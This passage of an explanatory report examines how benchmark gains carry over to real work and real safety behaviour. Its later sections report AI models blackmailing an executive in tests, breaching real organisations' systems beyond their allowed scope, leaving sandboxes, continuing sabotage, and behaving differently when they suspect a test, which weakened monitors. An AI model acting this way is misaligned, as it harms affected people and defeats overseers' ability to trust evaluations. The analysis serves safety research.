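The same calculation gives an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, which coincidentally matches Naam's adjusted figure. The gap is wider at 80% because success at OpenAI falls slowly as tasks get longer. The odds of success drop by only 37% between the two groups of tasks, whereas they typically halve in the example above. With such a shallow curve, agents are reliable only on very short tasks. The curve is probably this shallow because much of the failure has nothing to do with length. For example, an agent that lacks access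 to a system will fail at even a ten-minute job in it.

Fithian's result is another reason to interpret the horizon lengths cautiously. On METR's tasks, difficulty barely changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, and both companies' 80% horizons are in that range. A slight improvement in reliability could therefore move such a horizon from 9 minutes to 30. Real tasks may not follow this pattern, but if they do, the ratio of the horizons exaggerates how far behind the agents are.

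Repeating the calculation for March shows how the horizons at OpenAI changed.

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons would have grown 3.9-fold over the same seven months. Naam is therefore right that the gap has been growing, and also that progress at 80% success has been slow. But at 50% success, the horizon at work doubled about every five months. That is 1.4 doublings over the seven months, compared with 1.9 on the benchmark, which gives a transfer ratio of about 0.7.

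These numbers are rough because each column is based on two success rates, the delegated tasks may have changed, and the 80% horizons lie far outside the two-to-eight-hour range that the rates cover. Naam observes that a steady exponential soon closes even a hundredfold gap, which is only seven doublings. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, which would take about two years at the 50% pace and eight years at the 80% pace. That difference comes from a few percentage points in a company's internal records, so neither estimate is much use as a forecast.

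The relevant horizon depends on the work. An agent that succeeds half the time on two-hour tasks saves a lot of effort if someone can check the result in a minute. An agent that issues refunds without supervision needs to be far more reliable than 80%, so the improvement since March may have helped very little with that job.

### Work that people graded by hand

OpenAI's figures come from one company's shifting mix of tasks. A cleaner way to compare models is to give them all the same real work and have people judge it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how Epoch AI did this with tasks from its own research. On every task, all six models fell short of the standard Epoch expects of an employee, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor when analysing a data centre.

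Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. On Epoch's own work, Astra averaged 65% of the employee standard and Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher. Their index scores would not have helped someone choose between them for this work.

Two models can tie on an index and still differ in the skills it combines, and employers need particular skills. Epoch's graders found that models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings. A benchmark whose questions each have one correct answer barely tests for these weaknesses. The 17 points are not a general measure of the two models, because they come from one small organisation's work and another employer's tasks might favour Astra.

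The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI introduced in October 2025, covers a wider range of work. Its projects are jobs that freelancers had already completed for pay, such as product animations, architectural drawings and small games. Many took the freelancer more than a day. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human graders compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version.

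The best agent at the launch completed 2.5% of the projects to that standard, and eight months later the best result was 16.1%. With 240 projects, the gain of 13.6 percentage points is uncertain by about five points either way. The completion rate rose more than sixfold, but a client who hired the later agent would still have to reject about five projects in six. The index lacks two of the usual controls, since no program grades the work and nobody designed the projects as a test. It is still not quite field evidence, because no client is waiting for the work or available to answer questions.

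Hand grading is slow, but the index found that language models were too generous when used in place of human graders. Epoch similarly found that models preferred their own output to better human work.

A lenient automated judge distorts success rates more than it distorts the gain between two agents, as long as it is equally lenient with both. Suppose it passes every acceptable project and also 10% of the unacceptable ones. It would report success rates of 12.3% and 24.5% instead of 2.5% and 16.1%. Both rates are much too high, but the reported gain of 12.2 points is close to the true gain of 13.6. The greater danger is that the judge passes a larger share of the newer agent's unacceptable projects, perhaps because they look more polished. Part of the reported gain would then come from better appearance, and only human grading of both agents' work would reveal this.

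### Developers with and without AI

Most professionals use an agent alongside their own work, so employers want to know more than how many projects it can finish alone. In 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers, who worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools. The developers took 19% longer with AI (95% interval, 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

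The developers in the trial mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had impressive scores on coding benchmarks at the time. The trial is therefore a striking example of a level gap, but a narrow one, because the developers had years of experience with their projects and so had the most context and the least to gain from help. Like most of the medical trials, it also compared AI with no AI rather than a new model with an old one.

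METR began a second study later in 2025 with some of the same developers and many new ones. Returning developers took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New developers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, but the estimate for returning developers moved from a clear slowdown in the first study to a probable speed-up.

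In February 2026 METR announced that it would redesign the study because wider use of AI was biasing which developers and tasks it included. Some developers no longer wanted to take part if they might have to work without AI, and others withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. The remaining developers and tasks tended to have less to gain from AI, so the true time savings were probably larger than the estimates. It is impossible to tell how much larger from the tasks that remained. Better models can't fully explain the change since 2025 either, because the tools, the tasks and the developers' experience with AI had also changed.

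Even a perfect trial of this kind would miss work that people take on only because AI has made it quick enough to be worthwhile. METR distinguishes between how much AI speeds up old tasks, how much it speeds up new ones, and how much it increases the value of the work done. Suppose a developer uses an agent to build a chart in one hour that would have taken ten by hand. If the chart was worth only two hours of her time, which is why she had never made it before, she worked ten times as fast but gained one hour, not nine. A company that added up the hours its agents saved on tasks like this would greatly overstate its gain.

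Workers' opinions don't settle whether newer models increase their output. Infobae reports a poll in which 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers said they would rather have the company's newest internal model than a mid-career engineer together with a model from 2024. But the developers in METR's first trial were also sure that AI had helped them. The poll shows how much the researchers value the new model, and their actual increase in output could be quite different.

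A pilot study avoids several of these problems by giving everyone the same task and varying only the model. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of their own working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. They were randomly assigned to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast.

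No developer had to work without AI, so they had less reason to decline to take part, and none could choose an easier task. The design also measures how much more people get done with the new version of a model, which is what an employer choosing between two versions wants to know. In this pilot, the gain did carry over to the people using the model. However, the task was a single piece of programming with a running time that a computer could measure. METR has yet to repeat the comparison on work such as designing an evaluation, where its staff found nothing useful in the models' output.

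## Safety tests that the model may recognise as tests

Safety tests measure how often a model does something it shouldn't, such as deceiving a user or accessing systems without permission. A model that recognises a safety test may only have to behave well until the test is over to score well, whereas a model that recognises an office task as a test still has to do the work.

In a well-known test set in a fictional company, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an executive in 96 of 100 runs. According to Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in May 2026 that several later models scored zero on the same test, but that their prior knowledge of it might have influenced the result. The later models may be less inclined to blackmail, or they may have learned to recognise the test. Anthropic has said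 that "safer than its predecessor" means a model "scored better on a set of evals someone built", as quoted in Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

### How much a low score can hide

Suppose a new version of the support agent acts unsafely in 2% of safety tests, down from 10% for the old version. The old version never recognised a test, so assume that it also acts unsafely with 10% of real customers. The new version recognises 90% of the tests. Its score is a weighted average:

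2% = 0.9 × a + 0.1 × b

Here a is the new version's unsafe rate in the tests it recognises, and b is its unsafe rate in the others. If the new version never mistakes a customer for a test, and the unrecognised tests are otherwise typical of real use, b is also its unsafe rate with customers.

If recognition makes no difference, a and b are both 2%. If the agent behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, a is 0% and b is 20%. The agent might instead behave worse when it thinks nothing is real, and b could then be as low as 0%, with a at 2.2%. The rate with customers can therefore be anywhere from 0% to 20%, and the transfer ratio for the eight-point improvement ranges from 1.25 to −1.25. At −1.25, the new version is twice as dangerous as the old one.

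The range widens quickly as recognition approaches 100%.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Highest real unsafe rate that a 2% score allows |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2% |
| 50% | 4% |
| 90% | 20% |
| 96% | 50% |
| 98% or more | 100% |

The engineers can narrow the range by scoring the unrecognised tests separately. Of the 500 tests, the agent acted unsafely in ten and did not recognise 50 as tests. If all ten unsafe actions were among those 50, the real rate is probably between 11% and 33%. If only one was, the best estimate is 2%, but 50 tests are so few that the rate could still be about 10%, no better than the old version. The unrecognised tests may also be unusual, for example because they offer less opportunity for harm.

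False alarms in real use would also change the calculation. If the agent behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, and wrongly suspects one with 30% of customers, the worst case falls from 20% to 14%.

### Measuring suspicion

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to read the text in which a model reasons before it acts, and count how often it mentions being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models before their release. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. (An alignment evaluation tests whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended.)

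That figure can't go directly into the table above, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without being convinced of it. The figure also covers only tests. If the model considered that possibility just as often during real work, there would be less reason to expect it to behave differently in tests.

Models also don't write down everything that affects their decisions, and the number of comments they make about being tested can change just because their phrasing has changed. Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, made about 30% more of these comments than Claude Opus 4.6. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the subject, attributes this mainly to more refusals and different wording in those refusals.

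Frequent mentions of being tested can still make a test uninformative. The evaluation company Apollo Research found no serious misalignment in preliminary tests of Opus 4.6, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo drew little from the result, according to the model's system card, as quoted by Ivanov.

Testers can also ask the model directly whether it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) considers separately whether a model tends to distinguish tests from real use and whether it can. A model that never raises the subject may still answer correctly when asked.

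A model's answers depend on how the question is asked. In its September 2026 assessment of several security incidents, Anthropic found that "What's going on?" often drew a different response from "Are you connected to the real internet?" When the investigators asked Claude Mythos 5 whether its actions might do real harm, it acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time, and 27% of the time when they described the answer as a private note that the operators wouldn't read.

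In the third method, researchers use tools that translate patterns in the model's internal activity into words, then judge whether the model is representing the situation as a test. Anthropic found such signals in Mythos Preview in about 29% of its main behavioural tests, in cases where the model's written reasoning didn't mention a test.

For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an AI investigator examine the internal signals in each test record and a judge score the record from 1 to 10. A score of at least 6 means that the model's suspicion that it was being tested appeared to affect a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum writer cheema (2026) reports that 43% of the Mythos 5.2 records scored at least 6, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. He objects that Anthropic doesn't say how much the choices changed or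 in which direction.

The tools' translations can include made-up explanations that don't match what the network is doing. Outsiders usually can't check the translations because they lack access to the network. Apollo Research (2026) argues that without this access, external evaluators may soon be unable to verify strong safety claims.

### From 39% to 3.1% in the sandbox

In November 2026 Anthropic published results from more than 1,800 scenarios run in a sandbox, an isolated area of a computer that an agent is not supposed to leave. The company had deliberately weakened the sandbox, and most of the tasks had no solution inside it. Help Net Security reports the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox. The table lists these shares beside the internal-signal scores, which come from a different set of tests.

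| Model | Used material outside the sandbox | Suspicion appeared to shape a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | – |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 35% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | – |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 43% |

Chance can't explain the improvement, because with this many scenarios the 3.1% is uncertain by less than a percentage point. For recognition to explain all of the improvement, Mythos 5.2 would have to recognise 92% of the scenarios as tests, behave perfectly in those, and act like Mythos 5 in the others. AISI's figure of 96% makes that conceivable. But if suspicion affected conduct in only 43% of the scenarios, the rate in the rest could be no higher than 5.4%, and most of the improvement would be real.

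Comparing Mythos 5.1 with Opus 5.5 also suggests that the improvement is real. Their suspicion scores are almost equal, but Mythos 5.1 left the sandbox more than six times as often, so something other than suspicion probably explains the difference. This evidence is indirect, because a model may be more suspicious in a sandbox than in the tests that produced those scores.

Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low. But Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which is the same model with stricter safeguards, voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes it harder to predict how they will behave in the real world.

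### Real systems that models called simulated

A test can also be misleading if the model mistakes real conditions for simulated ones. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security exercises. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the exercises, and the connection was live.

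At first Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to this error, because the models had repeatedly written that everything was simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September after finding that Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence that the system was real in the most serious incident. Separate copies of the model examined each piece of information from that incident on its own and judged 79% to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly concluded that the system was real at about 1% of its steps. At 72% it described what it saw as part of the simulation, and at the rest it did not address the question.

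The investigators then replayed the record from a point just before a harmful decision and added stronger signs that the target was real. The share of replays in which the model said the target was real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the added signs. It abandoned its original course only when a message stated outright that the system was live on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

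Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and recklessness in pursuit of the task. It found no sign that the models had goals of their own or tried to hide their actions. Opus 4.7 realised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission. An internal research model stopped when it concluded that the systems were real, but in most replays it carried on.

A similar incident occurred in AISI's own testing, which deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations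 where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad conduct as important evidence even when the model has written that it is in a simulation. This is reasonable, because a model that readily concludes that nothing is real may do the same in real use. The forum post *Should unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?* also argues that they should. Good conduct in a test that the model has recognised deserves less weight, since the model may have behaved well only because it recognised the test.

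### Building tests from real records

One remedy is to build the test from the record of a real job. A tester removes private details, cuts the record off just before an important decision and lets the new model continue from there. The surroundings look real because they come from actual work, including its spelling mistakes and irrelevant files. The support team could replay last month's refund disputes this way and count how often each version breaks the rules.

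Anthropic ran experiments using its incident records, and one shows an effect that an invented test could easily miss. The investigators inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. A short test that states the rule and then presents the temptation would measure a rate close to 90%, while a long job is more like the case with the earlier reminder.

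In a replay, a model may misbehave partly because the record it is continuing already contains misconduct, and another model has to invent the responses to its actions. Anthropic therefore also built complete simulated exercises modelled on the incidents. In one exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

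The newer models acted harmfully only after saying that their environment was simulated, which in this case was true. Anthropic is therefore cautious about how far their improved behaviour applies to the real world. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of their training or because they recognise the test. Some evidence favours training. When Anthropic added more alignment exercises to a model's training, the model showed less biased reasoning on a test that was not used in training.

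Testers without real records can imitate real conditions instead. UK AISI built a tool that simulates realistic surroundings for a model working as a research assistant in an AI laboratory. Neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research in these simulations, but when sabotage had already begun, Mythos Preview continued it at about twice the rate of Opus 4.6. AISI still couldn't rule out that the models behaved differently because they suspected a test.

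### Comparing tests with monitored use

A second remedy is to check the test's prediction against the model's behaviour in deployment. The team has to choose a kind of misconduct it can recognise in both settings and compare similar situations, because a safety test may present more opportunities for misconduct in an hour than a support agent encounters in a month.

Suppose the support team finds, for each version, 1,000 live conversations in which the agent could have broken a refund rule. If the test results carry over, careful readers should find about 100 violations by the old version and 20 by the new one. If they find 95 by the new one, most of the improvement seen in the tests did not carry over. An automated monitor reduces the work of counting but misses some violations, so the team should also run it on known violations to measure how many it catches. If it catches half, it will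 report about 10 violations when there were 20.

Anthropic's search for further incidents shows how much reading this can involve. Its first search covered about 141,000 records and missed one of the four incidents. A later search covered roughly 481 million, mostly from testing and training. An automatic filter selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Four in 481 million is not the models' rate of misconduct, because a model would have had the same opportunity in very few of those records.

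The findings also contradicted Anthropic's pre-release tests, which had given no warning of misconduct this severe. None of those tests had combined mixed signs of realism with a task that had no permitted solution.

Monitoring can fail for the same reason as the tests. Anthropic ran a newer monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, on the three incidents it had studied closely. The monitor would have caught two but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because it concluded from the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated. A new version of a model that explains away its actions more convincingly could therefore appear safer both in tests and in real use. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties that allow models to be monitored are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

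AISI's incident allows a rough comparison in the other direction. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people in 21% of runs (interval about 11% to 35%), and it frequently attacked in the simulated versions too. In this case the simulation reproduced conduct that had already occurred in reality, so such tests can be informative even when a model says they are simulated.

### Suppressing the signs of suspicion

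The third remedy, called steering, changes the model's internal activity during the test. The researcher collects pairs of situations that differ mainly in whether they look like tests, and records the network's activity on each. The average difference between the two groups gives a direction, v, that stands for "this is a test". During a safety test, the researcher replaces the activity h with

h′ = h − k × v

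where k sets the strength of the change. If the unsafe rate stays at 2% as the signs of suspicion fade, the good score probably didn't depend on them. If it rises to 12%, much of the improvement may disappear in real use.

Anthropic tried this on Mythos Preview (*System Card*, 2026), and the model's conduct became slightly worse. When Anthropic repeated the experiment on Opus 4.7 with the same three directions, deception rose more than it had in earlier models. The degree to which conduct depends on suspicion therefore varies between models, so a developer can't assume that a measurement from one model applies to the next.

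Steering tests the cause most directly, because it leaves the task and the grader unchanged. But subtracting a direction can also disrupt unrelated abilities, so unsafe actions may rise because the model is generally impaired. Subtracting random directions of the same size helps check for this. A steady score can also be falsely reassuring, because the model may represent its suspicion in a way that the chosen directions miss. This error is harder to detect.

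### Whether this supports a claim of low risk

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models is low, relying only partly on safety tests. It first argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to carry out harmful plans unnoticed. It then argues that it would very likely have noticed any severe misalignment that was present in all settings. As evidence, it cites its alignment tests, experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad conduct, and the training that these particular models received. Finally, it expects monitoring and restrictions to prevent most of the harm from misconduct that appears only in certain circumstances.

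Anthropic can rely on tests that a model may recognise because of the argument about covert capabilities. Redwood Research, a safety research group, explains that testers shouldn't expect to catch a misaligned model that often knows when it is being audited and can then hide its misalignment, but that the model's suspicion matters much less if it lacks the skill to hide. One limitation Anthropic lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. After the incidents, it raised its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low".

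METR reviewed the argument in October 2026 (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

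The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review, but METR says that nothing was redacted and that its conclusions didn't change before publication.

A judgement that rests on a model's limited capabilities has to be made again for each stronger model. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi reports that Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos 5.2 has stronger covert capabilities and that this weakens parts of its argument for a "low" rating. Anthropic keeps the rating because it considers the conclusion to have more support than it needs. But the lines of support are not fully independent, because the same claim, that everything was simulated, makes a test result hard to interpret and also fooled one of the monitors.
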